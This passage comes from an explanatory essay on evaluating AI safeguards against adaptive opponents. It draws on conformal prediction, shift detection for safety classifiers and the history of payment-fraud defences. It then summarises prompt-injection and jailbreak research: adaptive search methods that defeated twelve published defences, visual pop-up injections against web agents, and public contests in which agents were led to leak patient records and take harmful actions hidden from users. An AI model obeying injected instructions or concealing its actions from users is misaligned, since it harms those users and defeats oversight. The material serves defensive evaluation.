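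The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With *d* = 10 and 100,000 labelled examples, *ε* is 5.9%. Reducing it to 0.1% takes about 600 million labelled examples and a test batch of the same size. For some classes of rules, no method can do better than a constant times √(*d*/*n*).

The guarantee also requires that some rule in the chosen class is exactly right and that the right answers don't change. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share *η* of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √*η*, which is around 10% when *η* is 1%. No known simple class contains the correct rule for deciding which chatbot requests are dangerous.

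### A correct average on any sequence

A chatbot usually has to answer each request before it sees the next one. Forecasters face the same situation, and they can be calibrated even if an opponent picks the outcomes. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes this as a game between a forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster can't randomise, Nature can prevent calibration. For example, it could make rain fall exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that rain follows every forecast below 50% and none of the others.

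Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who randomises can bring the forecasts and the observed frequencies as close together as desired. If the forecaster picks at random between a forecast just below 50% and one just above, the opponent must choose the weather without knowing which was picked. In this literature, the opponent may see everything except these random choices (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*). The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many forecasts.

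Such forecasts can be calibrated without being useful, like the predictor that gave every request the same 0.1% chance of failure. Foster and Hart (2023) consider weather that alternates between rainy and sunny days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on each rainy day and 0% on each sunny day, and another always gives 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to take an umbrella.

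Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, apply a related idea to prediction sets. A safety classifier could output "safe", "unsafe", or both labels when it is unsure. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to decide how readily to include a second label, so that the set contains the true label in, say, 90% of cases. The standard method assumes that new inputs resemble the examples. The adaptive method corrects itself after each result:

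*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ).

Here *α* is the error rate the developer wants, *αₜ* is the setting used for request *t*, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. A lower setting produces larger sets. The step size *γ* (a different quantity from the curvature above) is 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 10%, the first few steps might be:

| Request | Setting | Result | Next setting |
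|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | Miss | 9.55% |
| 2 | 9.55% | Correct | 9.60% |
| 3 | 9.60% | Correct | 9.65% |
| 4 | 9.65% | Miss | 9.20% |

One miss lowers the setting by as much as nine correct results raise it. An opponent who can cause a miss whenever one is possible will cause 23 in a row at the start. The setting is then below zero, so the method includes every label and cannot miss. After seven correct results the opponent can cause another miss, and from then on can cause one in every ten requests. Adding up the updates gives a limit of 0.1*T* + 21 misses in *T* requests, whatever inputs the opponent chooses. The general bound of Gibbs and Candès limits how far the miss rate can be above or below the target to 181/*T*, which is one percentage point after 18,100 requests.

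In a test on stock-market volatility, a version of the method with a fixed setting failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to its 90% target.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the standard one, because it holds only on average over the stream. A method could meet the target by including every label nine times out of ten and no labels the tenth time. All the misses could also fall on one kind of request, a problem that group-wise guarantees address.

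The method also needs the true label after every decision. If a developer hears about only half the misses and counts the rest as correct, the method will hold the recorded miss rate at 10% while the real one is about 20%.

### Detecting a shift in safety classifiers

Deployed safety classifiers rarely get such labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested what a developer can do without them. The study covered two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger ones based on language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different source. These 300 were mostly harmful prompts that were paraphrased, written in Singlish, placed inside long conversations, taken from public jailbreak collections, or extended with suffixes optimised to fool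 a classifier.

The monitor compared the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 safety scores with that of the first scores in the stream. In 694 of 800 runs, it raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. In the other 106 runs, it either raised an alarm before the change or also raised one on the matching stream. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from 23.5 prompts for DeBERTa on public jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

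These delays apply to a sudden and complete change from harmless to mostly harmful prompts. The alarms show that the scores changed, but not necessarily that the classifier became less accurate. In the long-conversation test, the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 texts contained only harmless material. The monitor detected those streams as well.

Gradual or partial changes are harder to detect. In simulations with DeBERTa, the new prompts had to make up 20% of the traffic before the monitor caught at least 80% of the changes, and it then needed about 365 prompts to do so. Two methods that accumulate small deviations detected changes when new prompts made up 4% of the traffic, but only after more than 900 prompts. The file-format questions in the running example, at 10% of requests after release, would fall between these two shares. When the harmless traffic came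 from a mix of sources, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated it on that mix.

The monitor did worst on successful attacks. On streams of 22 prompts with suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa, DeBERTa's own monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because a successful attack produces the same low scores as harmless prompts. A second classifier can help, since Llama Guard's scores differed sharply from DeBERTa's on 37 of 49 prompts that DeBERTa rated safe after an attack. But in a test with two closely related classifiers, an attacker with access to both fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that the classifiers had initially flagged.

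Leong also tested whether conformal prediction could recover after an alarm. The method reweighted each labelled example by its estimated traffic weight, which is how much more common that example had become. For DeBERTa on paraphrased prompts, the share of prediction sets containing the true label fell from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. For Llama Guard, it fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. For three of the four classifiers, the estimator separated the old and new prompts perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight and the reweighting had almost no effect.

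Compressing each prompt's internal representation to 32 numbers made the two sets of prompts overlap again. On public jailbreaks, coverage then rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure this recovery for the other shifts. The labelled examples were all harmless and the new prompts all counted as harmful, so the test also violated reweighting's assumption that only the mix of inputs changes. Leong did not measure how often the prediction sets contained both labels, and left the method of Gibbs and Candès for future work.

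### Rare and severe harms

A spam filter that misses a fifth of spam is still useful, and recipients can report what gets through. But if a chatbot helps someone build a biological weapon even once, the result may be catastrophic, and the developer may not find out for months, if ever.

Adaptive conformal inference can in principle be set to target one miss in 100,000 requests. Starting from that setting with the same step size, it allows at most about one miss more than the target, however an opponent chooses the requests. To do this, it includes both labels in its prediction set for the 99,800 requests after the first miss. If the developer refuses whenever the classifier is unsure, one miss causes the service to refuse all of those requests. Late labels weaken this protection. If a label arrives 1,000 requests late, an attacker can use the same successful prompt 1,000 times before the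 first correction.

Abstention is better suited to late feedback because the defender needs no labels for the attacker's inputs. However, the guarantee limits only the share of errors, so the permitted number grows with the size of the batch. An *ε* of 5.9% allows about 5,900 errors among 100,000 requests, and an *ε* of 0.1% allows 600,000 among 600 million. Under the theorem, those errors could be the most harmful answers.

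The order of moves may be the most useful part of the theory for severe harms. Rejectron's defender moves last, whereas a chatbot that answers immediately lets the attacker move last. On a few dangerous topics, a developer could delay answers to unfamiliar requests until it has seen what other requests arrive, though legitimate researchers would also have to wait. For systems that must answer at once, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check daily and flagging suspicious inputs afterwards. For a chatbot, this could limit how many people reuse a jailbreak, but the person who found it would already have the answer.

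## Payment fraud: long records of opponents who move to the weakest point

Card companies approve or decline an online purchase within milliseconds, investigate suspicious payments afterwards, and hear from cardholders about many of the frauds they missed. Banks and regulators also count fraud because it costs money, and their records go back far enough to show where fraudsters moved after a defence blocked one route.

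### Chip cards and online fraud

Anyone who copies the magnetic stripe on a payment card can make a working counterfeit, but a chip is very hard to copy. American shops had a financial reason to accept chips from October 2015, when a rule change shifted liability for some fraud. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report for the Federal Reserve that chips authenticated 3.2% of in-person card spending in 2015 and 26.4% in 2016. Counterfeit-card fraud fell from $3.05 billion to $2.62 billion. Fraud with stolen card numbers, which mostly happens online or by phone, rose from $2.88 billion to $3.46 billion. The totals for in-person and remote fraud of all types moved even further apart:

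| Card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Per $100 spent, 2015 | Per $100 spent, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68bn | $2.91bn | 12.17 cents | 9.34 cents |
| Remote | $3.40bn | $4.57bn | 15.45 cents | 18.71 cents |
| All | $7.07bn | $7.48bn | 13.55 cents | 13.46 cents |

A bank that tracked only counterfeit cards would have seen a 14% improvement, while the overall fraud rate hardly changed.

People were also shopping online more, which gives fraudsters more opportunities even if nobody changes tactics. The figures imply that remote spending grew by about 11%. At the 2015 fraud rate, that growth would have raised remote fraud to about $3.77 billion, accounting for only a third of the actual increase. A separate survey of banks found that the remote share of card fraud had barely changed between 2012 and 2015, before chips spread. Displacement probably explains part of the rest. But Gerdes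 and colleagues think better and more widely available techniques for online fraud also contributed, and they warn against inferring much from two years of data.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, shows that counterfeit-card losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Criminals typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries that have not yet adopted chips. Over the same period, cases of remote purchase fraud rose from 1.44 million to 3.20 million, but the total lost hardly changed, going from £432 million to £424 million, because the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. Total card fraud fell by about a third as a share of card spending, so the fraudsters' move online did not cancel out the decade's improvements in security.

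### Stolen codes and manipulated customers

European rules on strong customer authentication require two independent checks before a payment, such as a password and a code on the customer's phone, but exempt many small or low-risk payments. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and the euro area's central bank (ECB), covers the European Economic Area. In 2024, remote payments made up about 28% of card spending there and 83% of card fraud. Within the area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the recipient was outside the area, where the law may not require these checks, the fraud rate was about 17 times the domestic rate.

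These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the checks, because banks choose which payments to exempt. For bank transfers, the fraud rate was higher with strong authentication than without it. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the exemptions, which include transfers between a customer's own accounts, where fraud is rare.

They also suggest that fraudsters target exempt card payments, since most categories of exempt remote payments had higher fraud rates than card payments as a whole. Much of that gap exists because remote payments are riskier than in-person ones. The exemption for remote payments that a bank's own analysis rates as low-risk is more informative. The fraud rate for these payments was 0.08% to 0.09% in 2024, about the same as the 0.091% for all remote card payments. Either the banks' analysis was poor at finding safe payments or fraudsters had learned to make theirs look safe.

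Criminals can also get past the checks by tricking customers into revealing one-time codes, which, according to UK Finance, they use to buy something or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet. Losses from remote purchase fraud had fallen to £361 million by 2023, but the number of cases has since grown by half and losses by 17%.

In other scams, fraudsters manipulate victims into making the payment themselves. Such scams accounted for 65% of fraudulent bank transfers by value in the European Economic Area in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The total value of fraudulent transfers rose by 24% over the same period, to €2.5 billion, so manipulation accounted for all of the growth. EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed to stop, but that other types need new measures.

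In Britain, losses from payments that scammers tricked people into making rose by 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorised payments fell by 5% to £703.4 million. British banks check whether the name on the receiving account matches the name the payer entered. This helps when a criminal poses as the victim's solicitor and supplies new account details. Such redirection scams caused more than half of the losses from scam payments in 2020 and less than a quarter in 2025. The check does little against a fake investment, because the victim intends to pay that account. Losses from fake investments, fake goods, romance scams and advance fees rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. Some of that rise comes from older scams, because victims can take years to realise what happened and UK Finance counts a loss only once someone has confirmed the fraud.

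### What a scoring system's records leave out

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system that one of their industrial partners used. A payment passes through up to five layers:

1. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active.
2. Simple rules block obvious fraud, such as payments to an unsecured website.
3. Further rules, also written by experts, score the approved payments. A purchase on a different continent less than an hour after the last one might score 0.95.
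4. A statistical model estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once, including the customer's usual spending.
5. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and record whether each payment was genuine.

The company retrains the model on the investigators' findings and on disputes from cardholders. If nobody disputes a payment within a certain time, the company counts it as genuine. A fraud that both the model and the cardholder miss therefore enters the training data as a genuine payment.

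Much of the information also arrives late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a working system, the company had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Delay alone makes an estimate out of date but doesn't bias it. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), bias arises when the model's decision or the true answer affects which answers the company gets to see.

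Investigators' findings have this bias because investigators mainly check payments the model flagged. If the model tends to flag foreign purchases, they will confirm many foreign frauds and may never examine a new scheme that uses small domestic payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one model on investigators' findings and another on the later, more complete records, then combine the two models' predictions. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) adds active learning, which selects some payments for investigation because the results would improve the model.

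Blocked payments are harder to learn from because they never go through, so no cardholder will dispute them. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Michael Manapat of the payment company Stripe describes how the company retrained its fraud model after a year, using the same method and amount of data, and got a clearly worse model. The old model had been blocking the payments it classified as fraudulent, so the new one had to learn from what was left. Manapat says that fraudsters also adapt, but that this did not explain such a large decline.

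The same gap affects estimates of how much fraud banks prevent. UK Finance reports that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted. If a quarter of that sum were legitimate payments blocked by mistake, the true figure would be 64p. Banks can ask customers whether a blocked payment was legitimate, but they can't learn this from chargebacks (reversals of payments that cardholders dispute), because a blocked payment never goes through.

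Criminals who buy stolen card numbers make small payments to learn which cards still work, then use those cards for larger purchases. WhiteSight, a financial-technology research firm, reports that Stripe's older models caught 59% of these card-testing attacks on its largest customers, where the test payments were mixed in with ordinary purchases. A model trained on tens of billions of payments raised the share to 97%. Because the test payments are small, a company that measures only the money lost could overlook them until the larger frauds begin.

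### Letting a few blocked payments through

Stripe's remedy was to let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, then wait to see which were fraudulent. If a company flags 10,000 payments to block, releases 1% at random and finds that 40 of those 100 are fraudulent, it can estimate that about 4,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and 6,000 were legitimate.

This is the inverse probability weighting that Bansak and colleagues used for refugees: each released payment counts as one divided by its chance of release. The estimated number of frauds among the blocked payments is

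Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the released payments, *yᵢ* is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is the payment's chance of release. In the example, each of the 40 frauds counts as 100, which gives 4,000. If the company decides on each release independently, the standard error is about

√(Σ *yᵢ*(1 − *πᵢ*)/*πᵢ*²) = √(40 × 0.99/0.01²) ≈ 630.

Part of this error comes from chance variation in how many payments the company releases. The company knows it blocked exactly 10,000 payments, so it can instead multiply that number by the 40% fraud share among the released payments. This reduces the standard error to about 490 and gives a 95% range of roughly 3,000 to 5,000. Halving the width of this range would require four times as many releases.

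The company can now also estimate what share of all fraud it blocks. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score high enough to block. The company releases 5,000 of them at random, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which suggests about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds had low scores and went through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the random releases, the company would know only about the 10,000 frauds it missed.

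Releasing every blocked payment at the same rate wastes money on near-certain fraud. Stripe released more payments with scores just above the blocking threshold, where the model was least sure, and very few with the highest scores. A released payment that had a 20% chance of release counts as five payments, and one that had a 1-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000. Stripe found that its performance estimates for the previous 90 days jumped whenever one of these heavily weighted payments entered or left the period. In such cases, Manapat recommends making the chance of release fall less steeply as scores rise, or using more data. A company can measure the uncertainty in its estimates by repeatedly resampling its records with replacement and recalculating the result each time.

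The weighting treats payments as independent, but a fraudster may try a card ten times in a row, so Manapat suggests releasing or blocking the whole payment session together. Random release also lets some fraud through. At a rate of 1%, fraudsters can expect one release in every hundred sessions that would otherwise be blocked.

A payment company can afford this. At the British average of £132 per case, the 40 released frauds would cost about £5,300, and 60 legitimate customers would get their purchases. Manapat describes the cost as a budget that a risk team might set, for example $10,000 a month in fraud losses that the company deliberately accepts.

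### Comparing models on money and over time

The number of frauds can be misleading if their sizes change. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of remote purchase fraud cases in Britain more than doubled, but their total value fell slightly. To estimate the value of fraud among blocked payments, a company multiplies each term in the weighted sum by the amount of the payment. This estimate is less certain than the estimated number of frauds, because a few large payments can dominate it. If 39 of the 40 released frauds were for £100 and one was for £5,000, the estimated total would be £890,000, and the £5,000 payment would account for more than half of it.

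Random release lets a company test any number of candidate models or blocking thresholds on the same records. But the fraudsters in those records faced the old model, so the records can't show how they would respond to a new one. A company can learn more by sending a random slice of live traffic to the new model while the old one handles the rest. Both models then run in the same season, with the same customer base and new scams, so differences between their results are easier to interpret than differences between one month and the next. The company still has to release some blocked payments in both slices to learn how often each model blocks legitimate customers.

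Live comparisons need a lot of fraud to reach a firm conclusion. If 1,000 fraudulent payments reach each model, and the old one misses 100 and the new one 80, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. Testing the new model on a small share of payments may also make it look better than it is, because fraudsters have little reason to study a model that handles 5% of payments. They have more reason to look for its weak spots once it handles all payments, so companies need to keep measuring after the full launch.

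A company can track how a fraud model's performance changes as the model ages. The latest weeks will look too good because many disputes have yet to arrive, so the company should compare each week's fraud after the same waiting period. Stripe allowed 60 days for disputes when it trained its models. Continuing to use an old model on a small random share of payments helps explain any decline. If the old model misses 5% of fraud and a newly trained one misses 2% in the same week, retraining reduces missed fraud by 3 percentage points. If both miss 5%, fraudsters may have found a method that the training data don't reveal.

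### What AI developers can and can't copy

The history of chip cards suggests that an AI developer should judge a new safeguard by the total harm that still gets through by any route. If the developer blocks one jailbreak and users switch to another, a test of the first jailbreak will show success even though the block made little difference to most of those users.

Totals of this kind are much harder to get for AI than for payments, because users who wanted a harmful answer don't report it. A developer that treated every unreported answer as safe after 60 days would misclassify most of the serious failures. Scams in which the victim authorises the payment are closer to the AI case, since the payment can look normal until long after the money has gone.

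Random release is also poorly suited to AI safety. A bank can refund £132, but a developer can't take back instructions for a biological weapon. If the developer released even 1% of blocked requests for such instructions, a persistent user would eventually get an answer. For minor rule violations, such as crude jokes, the harm may be acceptable.

For severe harms, the nearest substitute is to have people review a random sample of both allowed and blocked requests. The developer has an advantage over a bank here, because it can still read a request after the system blocks it. It could also have the model write the answer in a secure setting and show it only to a reviewer. The weighting works the same way as for payments.

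For example, a filter might block 2,000 of a million requests. Reviewers read 200 of the blocked requests, chosen at random, and judge 120 of them harmful, which suggests 1,200 correct blocks. They also read 1,000 random allowed requests and find two harmful ones, which suggests about 2,000 misses. By these estimates, the filter caught 37.5% of the harmful requests. But two cases are very weak evidence, and the 95% range for the misses alone runs from about 240 to 7,200, so the filter may have caught anywhere from 14% to 83%.

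Reviewers can narrow this range by reading more of the requests that the filter almost blocked, as long as they record each request's chance of being selected for review. They still have to read some low-scoring requests, since these may include successful attacks. A single attack found among them may count as thousands of requests and shift the estimate, as rare releases did at Stripe.

Developers can also compare safeguards without exposing anyone to a weaker one. A new filter can score live requests in the background while the old one makes the decisions, and reviewers can read a random sample of the requests where the two filters disagree. Unlike a live comparison, this doesn't show how users would respond to the new filter's refusals.

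Human reviewers make mistakes, and reading private conversations requires strict limits on access. Reviewers can also miss a dangerous project if someone splits it into questions that look harmless one at a time, so sampling whole accounts would reveal more than sampling single messages.

Reviewing random requests, like random testing before release, is unlikely to catch the rarest harms. If one request in ten million leads to a catastrophic answer, reviewers who read 1,000 random requests a day would find one about every 27 years. To find such failures sooner, a developer has to search for them deliberately, with testers who change their approach as attackers would.

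## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Researchers have deliberately searched for attacks that beat defences which had already done well against a fixed set of attacks. Many of these experiments use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. An agent is a model that acts through software tools. The user is normally the victim of a prompt injection, not the attacker as in a jailbreak.

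### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some of the defences add reminders to the model's instructions or train the model on known attacks. Others filter inputs and outputs, or run a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. An adaptive search raised the rate to 96%.

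Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search. Each one generates attacks, scores the results and uses the most promising attacks to generate more.

- **Gradient search** uses the model's internals to calculate which changes of wording would bring it closer to the forbidden answer. Nasr and colleagues consider this unreliable for text and used it against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacker model. In each session the attacker makes five attempts and sees the defended model's response and a score after each one.
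- **Evolutionary search** has a language model rewrite the best attacks so far, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **Human attackers** competed in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they expected to work best. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the attacker model sometimes learned to get high scores without a meaningful attack.

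The evolutionary search gives the most direct comparison between adaptive and fixed attacks, because Nasr and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's standard fixed attack against the same models and defences. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded, for two models and six of the defences.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
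|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence would have got a perfect score against it, including one that did nothing. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% with Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness. That fits their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the 28-point drop on GPT-5 Mini is hard to attribute to chance in a set of 80 scenarios. However, the search results also varied a lot between runs.

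PIGuard, a filter, held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The 96% for MetaSecAlign is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 queries worked. Successful searches took a median of 37 queries. If every query had the same chance of success, that median would correspond to about 2% per query. The fixed attack used a single template, so part of the gap between the two columns comes from making more attempts. To measure how much comes from adaptation, a tester would have to make the same number of attempts without using feedback.

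### How much the attacker can spend

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. This is standard in computer security, where a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day doesn't count as secure. They tested whether each defence could withstand a strong attack, and did not try to measure how much work it takes to break one, which other testers report in hours.

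This assumption makes the results less relevant to ordinary misuse. Someone who wants one forbidden answer is unlikely to train an attacker model, and can't see a filter's confidence scores, which the evolutionary search used against the filters. The adaptive rates therefore overstate how often such a person would succeed. But in the table's Gemini 2.5 Pro results, the search needed a median of only 13 to 46 queries where it succeeded. A patient person could send that many in an afternoon, though the search also had a strong language model to write them.

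The defence MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the attacker's search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about this check, and in 95% when the attacker knew the design.

These experiments find inputs with a high failure probability *f* in the covariance identity, and give some idea of how hard they are to find. They don't measure the traffic weight *w*, which depends on how many people will look for such inputs or copy them from someone else. Even if adaptive attacks succeed against a defence 96% of the time, little harm may result for years if nobody has a reason to attack it. A developer needs other evidence to estimate how likely an attack is.

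### Later experiments and smaller gaps

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a few months before the paper by Nasr and colleagues, criticised developers for testing several defences mainly with a single injected instruction. It found that some of these defences failed even against existing attacks and did worse against adaptive ones.

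*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, late 2026) extended the comparison to agents that browse the web. The attacker controls a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice but leads to a harmful page or download. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could try ten versions of each page. Against SnapGuard, a defence that inspects screenshots, the attacker's success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for agents that see both the screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and links, and from 24.3% to 78.3% for agents that see only the screenshot.

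For most of the other defences, adapting the attack raised the success rate by only a few percentage points, because the fixed pages already succeeded at least 87% of the time. A small gap between fixed and adaptive results can mean that the defence was already failing against the fixed attack. Results also depend heavily on which fixed attack is used. When Zhang and colleagues used pop-ups from an earlier benchmark, which openly state the malicious task, several defences kept the success rate near zero.

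Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their own attack pages. Its failure rate on the fixed attack fell from around 90% to zero, but it raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agents and 76.7% for the others, up from 1.1%. The zero failure rate, too, was measured on known attacks.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. They took the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack on each defence, then averaged each across the defences. On one small open model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, it was 11.5 points higher for adaptive attacks. The fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones were tested on only 40 of these,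 which the researchers describe as vulnerable. This probably raised the adaptive rate, so the gap could be even smaller if both were tested on the same cases.

He and colleagues also present their own defence, which trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. None of six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded more than 10% of the time against it. This is better evidence than a test on fixed attacks, but the people who built the defence also chose the attackers, and the twelve earlier defences had also looked good in their developers' tests.

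Rules enforced outside the model may be harder to get around. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks every action of the agent against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically against Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers, who work for a security company, tested one small model with one handmade attack. They suspect that the disguise meant to fool Progent also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

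A more basic reason to expect such defences to hold is that untrusted text can't add new actions if the agent settled on its actions before reading it. Nasr and colleagues left defences of this type out of their search because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. These defences only suit tasks that an agent can plan in advance, so they can't protect an assistant that has to read an email to find out what to do next.

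*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To test the probes, the Google researchers first built an attacker that revised each prompt in response to feedback. It did not do significantly better than asking a model once to work the harmful request into a story, so they used the simpler method.

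The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 8.6% of plain harmful requests, 2.4% of requests with publicly known jailbreaks added, and 42.5% of the stories. A developer who tested only the known jailbreaks would have concluded that disguising a request made it easier to detect. In this case, most of the failures that the fixed test did not reveal came from new wording, and feedback to the attacker added little.

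### Two public contests

Public contests show what many people can find when they compete for prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran two large ones, with AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of their deployment, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to commit every type of violation the contest asked for.

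Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks, covering 44 scenarios, and ran them against 19 models. One attack per scenario caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models, including some that had not been in the contest. All of these attacks had already worked on some model, so the rates apply to an attacker who has a list of proven attacks.

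The second contest covered only prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

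Some of the rules made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked companies to switch off the extra filters that normally protect their models. Another rule made attacks harder by letting participants plant only one piece of text, with no follow-up to the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues consider the rates an upper limit for single-step attacks of this kind.

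Across all models, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first contest and 3.2% in the second. The contests used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so models may have improved despite the similar rates.

### Attempts, tasks and people

The same contest can produce a success rate of 3% or 100%, depending on the denominator. Suppose 100 people each make 100 attempts at one task. Ten of them are skilled and succeed on 5% of their attempts, while the other 90 succeed on 0.1%. About 59 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, so the rate per attempt is 0.59%. About 18% of the participants succeed at least once, including nearly all of the skilled ones. The rate per task is 100%, because somebody almost certainly succeeds.

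In this example, the rate of 0.59% does not describe either group of participants. The skilled ones succeed more than eight times as often, and the others about a sixth as often. The weaker participants' results are more relevant to a developer worried about casual users, and the best participants' results are more relevant to one worried about determined attackers.

Participation in real contests is very uneven. In the second Gray Swan contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, three people attempted all 29 scenarios on which the researchers also ran their evolutionary search. The best of the three succeeded in 75% of them, the search succeeded in 69%, and the other two people did worse than the search. All the participants together succeeded in 100%, so a developer who had hired only the best of the three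 as a tester would have missed a quarter of the scenarios in which an attack could succeed.

Some tasks are also much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, we would expect participants to succeed at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in 13. The successes were therefore concentrated in a few scenarios, though participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. A user who learned which scenarios those were would succeed far more often than 0.5% of the time.

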